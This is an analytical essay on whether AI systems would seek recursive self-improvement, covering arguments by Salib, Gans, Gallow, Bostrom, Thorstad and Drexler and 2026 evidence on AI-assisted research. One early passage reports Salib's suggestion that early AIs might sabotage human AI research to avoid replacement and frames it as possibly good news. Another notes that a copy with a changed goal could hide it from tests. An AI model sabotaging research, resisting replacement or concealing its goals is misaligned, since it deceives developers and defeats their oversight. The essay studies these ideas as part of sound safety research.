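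The evidence from people is also mixed. It suggests that the ability to see the risk comes early, but people who see it continue to build more capable AI. GPT-4, the leading model when Salib wrote, could readily explain why a cleverer successor might threaten an AI, but this doesn't establish that a similar system would act on that argument.

Salib argued that if aligning a successor turns out to be easy, which would make the dangerous orders more likely, people would probably solve alignment soon as well, so the world would be safer than it looks. This argument works if the two problems are equally hard. But an AI with a short, explicit goal may have a much easier task than people, whose goals are numerous and vague. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might pass on that goal perfectly before its builders had agreed on what they wanted from it. Goal preservation would then deter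 the AIs whose goals most resemble human ones from improving themselves, but not those with a single simple goal.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

One AI's restraint is not enough to prevent an intelligence explosion if another AI goes ahead. If twenty AIs can improve themselves, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so despite the risk, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. It might be the one that has misjudged *q* or that cares least about keeping its present goals.

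Salib recognised this problem and thought that AIs could handle it better than people. Each might show the others its code so that they could check its intentions. Exact copies could predict one another, because each would know what it was about to do. There would also be very few AIs at first, and if there were only one, it wouldn't have to negotiate with anyone. He added that AI development may resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt, where everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Cooperation is easier to sustain in a stag hunt than in an arms race, where each side does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

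People would go on building new AIs, and some of these might not see the risk. So Salib suggested that the first AIs might also try to stop human progress on AI, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. They would have another reason to do so, since people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. He presented this sabotage as possibly good news, because the AIs might prevent people from destroying themselves.

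But the prospect of replacement can also give an AI a reason to improve itself. Suppose the chess robot expects its owners to scrap it after 500 days in favour of a model that doesn't play chess. Without the rewrite, it can expect 50,000 wins. If the rewrite would make it good enough to keep its place for the full 1,000 days, it is worthwhile when 108,900 × (1 − *q*) is more than 50,000, or when *q* is below about 54%. A robot that would have refused a 10% risk to its goal now has good reason to accept a 50% risk. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that are in no danger of being replaced, and there may be few of these.

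### Gans's paperclip economy

An economist had made a related argument several years earlier. Joshua Gans (2017), of the University of Toronto, asked in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* whether an AI that wants paperclips would really take over the world to make them. He used an economic model called the jungle, in which stronger agents simply take what weaker ones have. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and the person of strength *s* holds *f*(*s*) in resources. If the AI can build up its own strength to a level *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*), its net gain is

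∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*y*</sup> *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

The integral is everything owned by people weaker than *y*. If each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, the AI's best option is to become stronger than everyone and take everything, which is the familiar disaster scenario.

Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power as fast as possible requires an AI that specialises in power. The paperclip AI starts with no power, so a power specialist would soon be stronger than its maker. The specialist would also have a different goal and would want its maker's resources. The paperclip AI would therefore face the same control problem as people, and would end up with no paperclips. Gans concluded that it would never switch on the power specialist.

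But the paperclip AI would switch on a research specialist, because that machine has no power and its maker can withhold resources from it. Suppose the paperclip AI has ten units of metal and can make one paperclip from each. If it spends three units on research that doubles the yield, it can make 14 paperclips from the other seven. The research specialist won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason its maker won't. So in this model an AI would decline to become more powerful but would become better at research, which is the kind of improvement an intelligence explosion needs.

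Gans's result therefore bears less on the motive than on the fifth premise, that the AI has the access, equipment and time to make the improvement. An AI without power can get resources only through voluntary trade, so people could refuse to supply it.

Salib objected to two of the assumptions: that self-improvement requires separate, narrower AIs, and that the first AI cannot align them. Gans had discussed both. On alignment, he considered a power specialist whose only goal is to hand over whatever it acquires. He thought it might still hoard resources, because it could never be sure that its maker would not need it again. On separate AIs, he accepted that the disaster would return if a single AI could improve itself and keep its original goal. He wrote that his paper could not answer whether an AI can do this, though the chess robot does improve itself and keep its goal when *q* is zero.

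### Improvements that leave the goal alone

A person who buys a faster computer doesn't worry that it will change what they want. An AI could similarly move to better processors, add memory or train a separate program for a narrow task without touching the part that contains its goals. If *q* is close to zero for such changes, the need to preserve its goals gives the AI little reason to delay them, and it could use the extra ability to study riskier changes.

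Salib accepted that faster hardware would be a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement", but he saw two difficulties. An AI might need to do a great deal in the physical world to get the hardware, perhaps even build a chip factory, and people would be more likely to notice. Large increases in speed might also change an AI's goals indirectly. A simulated human brain running thousands of times faster than normal would find conversation with ordinary people unbearably slow, and might soon want different things. This second objection is a good one for minds like ours, but it is less clear that greater speed would change the goals of an AI built to play chess.

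Salib was also wary of an AI that makes millions of exact copies of itself. Even with the same goal, the copies would compete if that goal referred to the machine that holds it ("maximize the metal that *I* bend"). Copies with a common goal might still not achieve it together, since companies and governments often do things that none of their members want. An AI could reduce this risk by giving each copy a single task and deleting it afterwards. It could also keep a backup and test every change on a copy before adopting it. But tests lower *q* only if they would reveal a changed goal, and a copy with a new goal would have a reason to hide it.

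Another reply is that a maximizer would keep improving itself despite the risk to its goal. Suppose that each rewrite takes no time, raises the chess robot's rate of winning by 10%, and has a 5% chance of destroying its goal. Each rewrite then multiplies the robot's expected wins by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, so it should always make the next one. If it plans 48 rewrites in a row, the number of machine-built steps in the illustration of Chalmers's argument, its expected rate of winning rises to more than eight times the original, while the chance that it still wants to win at chess falls to about 9%. Most people would find this reckless, but it is the right choice for an agent that values every win equally under expected utility theory, which the case for the drive also relies on.

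Self-improvement can also continue after a system loses its original goal. A robot whose goal has changed from playing chess to sorting mail can still benefit from greater ability. Goal preservation can prevent an intelligence explosion only if systems foresee that improving themselves would change their goals, and decline to do it. If they don't foresee this, each machine may have a different goal from the one before, and the machines may keep getting more capable.

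*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI could let its goals drift without being irrational, and Salib's argument would be somewhat weaker. But the chess robot's calculation doesn't depend on a special rule about goals. The robot compares its total future wins with and without a rewrite, and it would win fewer games after a rewrite that stopped it from playing chess.

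### Whether almost any goal would produce the wish

The objections so far allow that an AI has a reason to improve and weigh other reasons against it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questioned the third premise of the combined argument, that greater capability would help with almost any final goal. He began by separating two claims that people often run together. It may be useful to *have* something without its being rational to *pursue* it. Being a billionaire would help him to get many of the things he wants, he wrote, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. (The paper *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related problem. It argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts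 support the alarming conclusions.)

Gallow then imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumed that nobody knows anything about her desires. In his model, each way the world could turn out, *W*, has a number *D*(*W*) for how much Sia wants it. He drew these numbers at random. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and knowing some of them tells an observer nothing about the rest. Sia is rational, so she chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where *D*(*W*) is the utility of world *W*.

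Gallow proved that for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options are to enhance her mind or not, an observer should put the odds at fifty-fifty. With three or more options the odds can differ, and they favour actions with predictable results. Suppose that all the numbers come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Seen from outside, the expected utility of an action then has a standard deviation of

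σ × √(Σ *P<sub>A</sub>*(*W*)²),

where *P<sub>A</sub>*(*W*) is the probability that Sia gives to world *W* if she takes action *A*. The standard deviation is σ for an action that is certain to produce one particular world, and σ/2 for an action that might produce any of four worlds with equal probability. Averaging over several worlds pulls the result towards the middle, so the predictable action is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. If Sia has one predictable option and two unpredictable ones of this kind, she will choose the predictable one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

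Gallow suggested that cognitive enhancement probably makes the future harder for Sia to predict, because she doesn't know what a cleverer version of herself would decide to do. So if random desires affect her choice at all, they make her slightly less likely to enhance herself. He did find that random desires favour goal preservation. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes she prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, in which she has the first prize and different desires. When the strength of her desire for each outcome is drawn from the same normal distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

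Critics objected that the result about pairs of actions ignores why people prepare, which is to make many later actions possible, as sharpening a saw does for future cuts. Suppose acting at once can lead to two possible outcomes, and improving first can lead to any of eight others. An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, so its favourite requires improving first 80% of the time. This is consistent with Gallow's theorem. The agent is no more likely to prefer any single plan that begins with improvement to a given alternative than the reverse, but there are four times as many such plans as plans that act at once.

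Gallow had already shown that Sia would be biased towards choices that allow more choices later, and that she would very probably pass up a prize today to wait for one of many others. But he denied that this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. If Sia could either end a game safely or play Russian roulette for the chance to face the same choice again, the bias would favour roulette. The disagreement is therefore about whether greater intelligence gives an agent more outcomes that it can reach on purpose, or mainly makes its future less predictable. The first seems much more likely if the agent can trust its later self to share its goals, but Gallow may be right about agents that can't.

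*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe with several regions. The agent chooses a sequence of actions, so it can prepare for later actions by gathering resources first. Some actions require resources and others produce them, and technology can count as a resource. Extra resources never reduce what the agent can do, so it has no reason to refuse an action that returns at least as many resources as it uses. It has a reason to take such an action whenever its best plan needs the extra resources. This is true even in a region whose condition doesn't matter to the agent.

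The model supports the drive to acquire resources better than the drive to become cleverer. Its agent already finds the best sequence of actions, so it has no use for a better mind. It also judges a plan only by the final state of the universe, so it is never in a hurry. Gallow gave the example of an agent, Sia, who is in a hurry. If her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time she spends improving herself delays the milk.

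Neither model describes how an AI would really get its goals. Developers train AIs for particular work, and Gallow accepted that this might make some desires far more likely than others. An AI that wants to cure diseases probably has a use for greater intelligence, even if an agent with random desires might not. But his results undermine the claim that "almost any" goal gives an AI reason to improve itself, if that claim rests only on the number of possible goals.

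### Goals that end, and better uses of the time

An AI with an ordinary task may not have enough time to benefit from making itself more intelligent. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post from about 2011, argues that designers would normally give an AI limits on time, space and energy along with its goal. On this view, a dangerous paperclip machine would require designers who had the skill to make it capable of taking over the universe but carelessly forgot to tell it when to stop.

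Limits of this kind also make an AI less willing to take risks with its goal. Suppose the chess robot only has to win 1,000 games in its 1,000 days. At 100 wins a day it needs about ten days, so its chance of success might already be 99.9%. A rewrite can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so the robot should refuse it if *q* is above 0.1%. The robot that wanted as many wins as possible could accept a risk about eighty times as high.

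Bostrom argued that even a limited goal can lead to unlimited effort. An AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it might keep counting and look for better ways to count. This may explain why it would never stop working, but not why it would risk modifying itself. If the chance of a miscount is one in a million, a more accurate mind can raise its chance of success by at most that much, and a rewrite more likely than that to change its goal would not be worth the risk. A deadline can also limit the motive for self-improvement, since an AI that cares only about what happens before five o'clock gains nothing from a better count at six.

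But bounded goals protect people only if every capable system has them. Many of the tasks people most want to give an AI, such as increasing a company's profits or advancing science, have no natural end. Bounded goals therefore weaken the third premise for some systems but not for others, including those most likely to have large resources.

The forum post also raises the problem of opportunity cost. Instead of improving its intelligence, an agent can use what it already has to pursue its goal directly, or spend its resources on something else, such as better sensors. Suppose the chess robot, rather than rewriting itself or carrying on as before, could spend ten days setting up a second board, which would raise its rate of winning by 15%. It would then get 113,850 wins, compared with 108,900 from the rewrite.

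With 1,000 days left, the robot should still both set up the second board and rewrite itself, and would finish with 123,970 wins. The second board only delays the rewrite. With 100 days left, it should set up the board and never rewrite itself, because the board makes up for the wins lost in setting it up within 77 days, while the rewrite needs 110 days to make up for its own losses. Opportunity cost weakens the fourth premise mainly for systems with little time. For systems with more time, it affects the seventh premise, which requires each improvement to follow soon after the last.

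A very capable system may also do best to act at once instead of improving itself first. An AI that understands its own workings well enough to pass on its goals intact has solved a problem that human researchers have not yet solved, so it may already be capable enough to achieve those goals.

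## Why wanting to improve is not enough

Suppose the chess robot can rewrite itself without any risk to its goal and has no better use for its time. It wins 100 games a day, has 1,000 days left, and has to stop playing for ten days to make each rewrite. By the rule worked out earlier, a rewrite that raises its rate of winning by a fraction *g* pays only if the robot has more than 10(1 + *g*)/*g* days left. If each rewrite yields half the gain of the one before, the robot soon stops:

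| Rewrite | Gain | Days left | Days needed to break even | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 110 | Rewrite |
| 2 | 5% | 990 | 210 | Rewrite |
| 3 | 2.5% | 980 | 410 | Rewrite |
| 4 | 1.25% | 970 | 810 | Rewrite |
| 5 | 0.625% | 960 | 1,610 | Play chess |

After four rewrites the robot is about 20% better than when it started, and it finishes with about 115,000 wins instead of 100,000. A longer life would hardly help, since even an endless series of rewrites would make it only about 21% better.

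If every rewrite yields 10%, the break-even point stays at 110 days, so the robot keeps rewriting itself for 89 rounds. It spends 890 days without playing a game, ends up about 4,800 times better, and wins about 53 million games in the remaining 110 days, assuming it can find enough opponents. The robot has the same motive in both cases, because its goal and its rule are the same, and only the yield of the rewrites differs.

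So far the robot has become better at chess without getting faster at rewriting itself. If each 10% gain also made it 10% faster at the next rewrite, the rewrites would take 10 days, then 9.1, then 8.3, and an infinite number of them would fit into 110 days. The pattern would obviously stop before then. If instead each rewrite took twice as long as the last, the robot would make only four and end up 46% better, even though each one still yielded 10%.

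### How capable a system has to be first

The returns may also depend on how capable the system is to begin with. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, started from half a century of programs that learned for a while and then stalled, including Lenat's Eurisko. Many AI researchers had concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall asked whether those programs had simply been below the level at which a program can improve itself without limit. He called that level "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program.

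The ability to build one's equal is not universality. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can build another like it, and the series can continue forever without any increase in intelligence. Speed may not be enough either. Hall wrote that chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. He suggested that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself explosively.

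The evidence against universality was that no known animal or program has it, and that people learn more slowly once they grow up. As evidence for it, Hall pointed to evolution, which should have stalled at single cells if every search eventually stops making progress. He also pointed to the Neanderthals, whose technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, until modern humans with slightly smaller brains replaced them. The scientific community persuaded him most, because science as a whole has no obvious limit to what it can learn, although individual scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die. He concluded that unlimited feedback requires a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist, and that a takeoff would therefore be slower than people feared.

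This is a better threshold than Good's, which compared the machine with a single person. But Hall was calm partly because he expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", and programming has turned out to be one of the things AI does best.

Universality also doesn't guarantee improvement fast enough for an explosion. Suppose the robot's first rewrite improves its ability by 10%, the second by a half of 10%, the third by a third of 10%, and so on. Its ability has no ceiling, so it is universal by Hall's definition. But doubling its ability takes about 620 rewrites, or 17 years, and doubling it again takes about 640,000 rewrites, or more than 17,000 years.

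### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described three possible results when a system keeps investing its thinking in better algorithms and faster computers.

In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more work. Suppose a system invests *w* units of thinking and gets back ln(*w*) units, where ln is the natural logarithm. An investment of 1,000 units returns about 6.91. If the system adds these to the 1,000 and tries again, it gets about 6.915, and later rounds return barely more. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then accomplish little more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

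In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy. The economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain, and for decades it has grown roughly exponentially without exploding. Any single AI would contribute only a tiny part of the world's research. Yudkowsky attributed this view, roughly, to Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year.

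Yudkowsky gave two arguments for expecting an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that greater intelligence had not become exponentially harder to produce, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that people have never been able to use their gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. He called his own summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is right, it is evidence only about the returns from increasing intelligence up to the human level, and an explosion depends on the returns from increasing it further.

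He also returned to Fermi's reactor to show how much delay matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, and because the reactor could not sustain itself without them, its output doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication factor but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before each improvement is like the reactor that depends on late neutrons, while one that only has to edit its software is closer to the reactor without them.

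Motive does affect the returns in one respect. An agent that wants to improve will look for the easiest improvement and try to get around obstacles, whereas a heap of uranium won't push out a control rod that a physicist has inserted. The agent should therefore do better than an undirected process. But it can only choose among the improvements that exist. When the best rewrite the first chess robot found was worth 0.625%, the robot could have been searching as cleverly as possible.

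### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the relation as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort put into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation holds no matter who does the designing. Letting optimization power grow with the system's own intelligence, *I*, adds the assumption that the system works on itself. The table compares growth with and without that assumption.

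| Recalcitrance | People do all the work, at a constant rate | The system does the work, in proportion to *I* |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | Exponential growth | Infinite in a finite time |
| Constant | Steady growth | Exponential growth |
| Rises as *I* | Growth that slows down | Steady growth |
| Rises as *I*² | Growth that slows down sooner | Growth that slows down |

A system moves from the middle column to the right-hand column if it wants to improve itself, or if someone puts it to work on its own design. This changes the system considerably in every row, but leads to an explosion only in the upper rows.

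Bostrom chose the top row. In his model people supply a constant effort *c*, the system adds its own, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which gives

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

Suppose that people alone would double a system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system starts out contributing as much to its own improvement as they do. In Bostrom's model, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports, its intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. If the system does no work on itself, its intelligence only doubles in those 18 months. Motive makes an enormous difference in this model, but only because Bostrom assumed that improvement gets easier as the system gets more intelligent.

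### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thought that Bostrom had no good evidence for that assumption. Bostrom had inferred it from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If computers double in capability at regular intervals while the effort spent on them stays constant, recalcitrance must be falling. But economists have estimated that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts also don't measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubted that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

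He had a similar complaint about Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers used Turing as his example, but Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and the rate of progress at one stage is poor evidence of the rate at others.

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He argued that the decline is due to the problems rather than the researchers, so handing the work to machines will not prevent it.

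This is a strong argument against Bostrom's top row, but the figures for Moore's law show that it isn't conclusive. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the count, even though ideas were getting harder to find. If the chips had done the research, progress would have sped up as long as each doubling of the count added more than about 14% to the research effort. (This ignores factories and money, which chips cannot replace.) An explosion is still possible with diminishing returns if research effort grows fast enough to make up for them.

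Thorstad would presumably reply that more computing power adds much less to intelligence than one might hope. He cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponentially growing computing power had brought only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against its original version grow exponentially. The argument needs a measure of how much more research a better system can do, and neither Thorstad nor Bostrom had one.

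He also expected bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Growth also eventually runs into physical limits, as transistors are doing now that they are only about ten atoms across. Both points are correct and imply that growth will stop somewhere, but they don't determine whether it stops slightly above the human level or far beyond it.

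Thorstad's best warning comes from demography. In 1960, researchers fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. Population grew very fast for a while, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. An intelligence explosion does not require infinite growth, though. Growth that leveled off at a thousand times human ability would have fit Bostrom's equation poorly but still left people far behind.

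Thorstad established that the case for explosive growth is weak, but he did not show that the singularity hypothesis is false. His wording moved toward this weaker claim. An earlier version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", and the published abstract calls them "undersupported". He still wrote that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which is more than his five reasons can support.

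### Estimating the returns in 2026

When Thorstad published his paper, there was little to measure, because AI systems did little AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used newer data to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up without more people or computers. In their model this happens if

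(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (extra points from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve, divided by how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues took both to be tripling every year, so the return is 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. On their estimate, the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

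Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity actually rises by about 9% for each point a model's score rises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported that its researchers felt four times as productive with Claude, and its newest model scored 16 points more than the one it had released early in 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues thought even the fourfold figure was very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point.

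On these numbers, AI research resembles the robot whose gains shrink, but that result could easily change because the first term is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, puts the improvement in algorithms at about sixfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 9.4%, barely above the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a figure of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the condition would be met. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They also expected the gain per point to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

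Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues called the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls on whatever AI is bad at.

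METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and it had seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

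*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's long-running forum thread, suggests that the doubling may have been a one-time boost from training Anthropic's models to reason at length. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast when the company started such training in 2024, a year earlier, and nobody credited AIs doing research for that. If Anthropic got the same boost, its doubling is little evidence that another will follow. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

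Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the feedback into three stages: better AI does more research work, more work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He judged the first stage much stronger than he had previously thought. He argued that the second had not yet hit the most severe bottlenecks, because research had already roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments. Milder bottlenecks could still arrive later. He became only slightly more confident about the third stage.

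The most dramatic figures concern pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) measured how badly 13 OpenAI models predicted computer code they had not seen. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This is an increase in output, but judging the returns also requires knowing the inputs. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with ample spare computing power, which would produce the same change in the rate without any feedback. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out what models learn afterwards through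 reinforcement learning, which is the stage at which they learn to write code and solve science problems.

Tests of how well AI does research have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues noted that recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. They cautioned that benchmark questions differ from the real problems of training a language model. They expected AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. If so, the returns may fall once the easily checked improvements run out.

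In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. She was assuming, in effect, that every rewrite yields as much as the last. Davidson thought the acceleration might or might not compound, but that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if it didn't.

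## When developers supply the motive

An intelligence explosion needs a motive at every generation, but the motive can belong to whoever directs the machine. Good wrote in 1959 that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Anthropic now works this way. The company wants better models, and its researchers hand much of the work of building them to the models they already have. Nobody attributes the recent acceleration there to a machine that wanted to become cleverer.

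When developers supply the motive, the combined argument no longer depends on its second, third and fourth premises: that the AI has a final goal, that greater capability would serve that goal, and that the AI has no stronger reason to decline. It depends instead on developers wanting a more capable system and being able to get their AI to work on it. It still depends on the claims about design ability, resources and returns.

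### Drexler's research tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest account of this alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He began with the tasks that make up AI research, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. Software can therefore take over one task at a time, and better AI makes the next task easier to automate.

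Suppose a new model takes 100 days of human work, 25 on each of four tasks. If software takes over one task, the same people can produce a third more models. If it takes over three, they can produce four times as many. Drexler saw no obvious limit to how much progress an hour of human effort could yield once software could do all four. This process improves AI without requiring any program to improve itself.

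Drexler separated the system that develops AI from the AI it produces. A program that builds a better translator doesn't change in the process. If it builds a better version of itself, people can test that version before replacing the old one. He expected developers to prefer this approach to a machine that rewrites itself, because they can pool the experience of many copies, train a new version on it, and release the result as a fixed piece of software.

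He took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. He thought that automated research was the most direct path to one, and that the mechanisms were already operating. He believed that people who expected an explosion to start with a self-improving agent had become complacent because they were waiting for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

He also argued that a machine must be good at developing AI before it can rebuild itself into a superintelligence. Developers will first have weaker systems with some of that ability, and they will use them to speed up ordinary research. By the time a self-improving agent is possible, they should already have superintelligent tools for any task they care about. They would gain little by putting the whole development process inside one agent, and would lose the chance to test the parts of that process.

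Drexler did not expect his tools to have a self-improvement drive. He thought of them as services that deliver a limited result in a limited time. A translator that stopped to gather resources would be worse at translating, so developers who optimized it would remove the habit, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination." The chess robot's rule leads to the same conclusion. An agent with a four-hour task might be able to spend the first hour making itself 10% faster, but the task would have to be 11 hours long for it to break even, so it should just start the task.

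Drexler's argument works less well for the services that matter most to an intelligence explosion. Acquiring more computing power is a distraction for a program that translates letters, but better algorithms and more computing power are part of the job for a program meant to make AI more capable. Developers optimizing such a program would have no reason to remove its tendency to seek them, and might strengthen it by accident. Drexler could reply that developers would still limit the program's time and budget, as any laboratory does with its staff.

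He did expect the organizations that use the services to pursue Bostrom's instrumental goals eagerly. A company wants to survive, acquire resources and become more capable, whether or not its software has those goals.

### Why companies may build agents anyway

Drexler argued that competition gives companies and armies a reason to want services rather than self-directed agents. But he conceded that people would probably build such agents unless others actively prevented it. Many researchers dream of building them, and services that can develop any kind of AI would make them easier to build. He also saw no sharp line between a safe set of services and a dangerous agent.

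Critics of Drexler's account have added an economic reason to build agents instead of services. A person who wants to make money may not want to choose among services, write instructions for each and check the results. An agent that could be told simply to earn as much as possible, and then work with almost no supervision, would be worth a great deal to its owner. Drexler's services might contribute as much to the whole economy, but the owner would have to manage them. This objection seems right about many customers, since supervision is expensive and they will pay to avoid it.

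Investors are also funding systems that improve themselves. In *Recursive Superintelligence*, the investment firm GV announced that it had co-led a $650 million funding round for a company of that name, which aims to teach AI to improve its own code. The company's plan is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI than to Drexler's collection of tools.

Language models have made self-modification more practical. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a system can now reason, act and describe changes to itself in ordinary language, so it has far fewer useless changes to search through. *Hyperagents* (2026) presents a system that modifies both its own behaviour and the procedure it uses to find modifications, much like the "type II" learning that Good described in 1959. Drexler may have been wrong to expect self-modifying agents to lose their practical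 value. But these agents still get their motive from people, as Eurisko did. The designers of the *Hyperagents* system chose its tasks and measures of success in advance and supervised every experiment.

The word "agent" can confuse the issue because it covers both a coding agent, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a task and then stop, and Omohundro's robot, whose goal lasts as long as the robot does. By 2026 AI companies had handed a great deal of research to coding agents, so Drexler was wrong if he meant that agents of any kind would play no part. His main claim, that AI can speed up AI research without any machine that seeks its own improvement, has held up well so far.

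### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has made this feedback loop an official goal. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the company said it intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision and help make further advances in AI. OpenAI also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

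Most of the September figures measure how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people in the research organization worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by use was using more than $600 worth a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November some were spending up to $23,000 a day.

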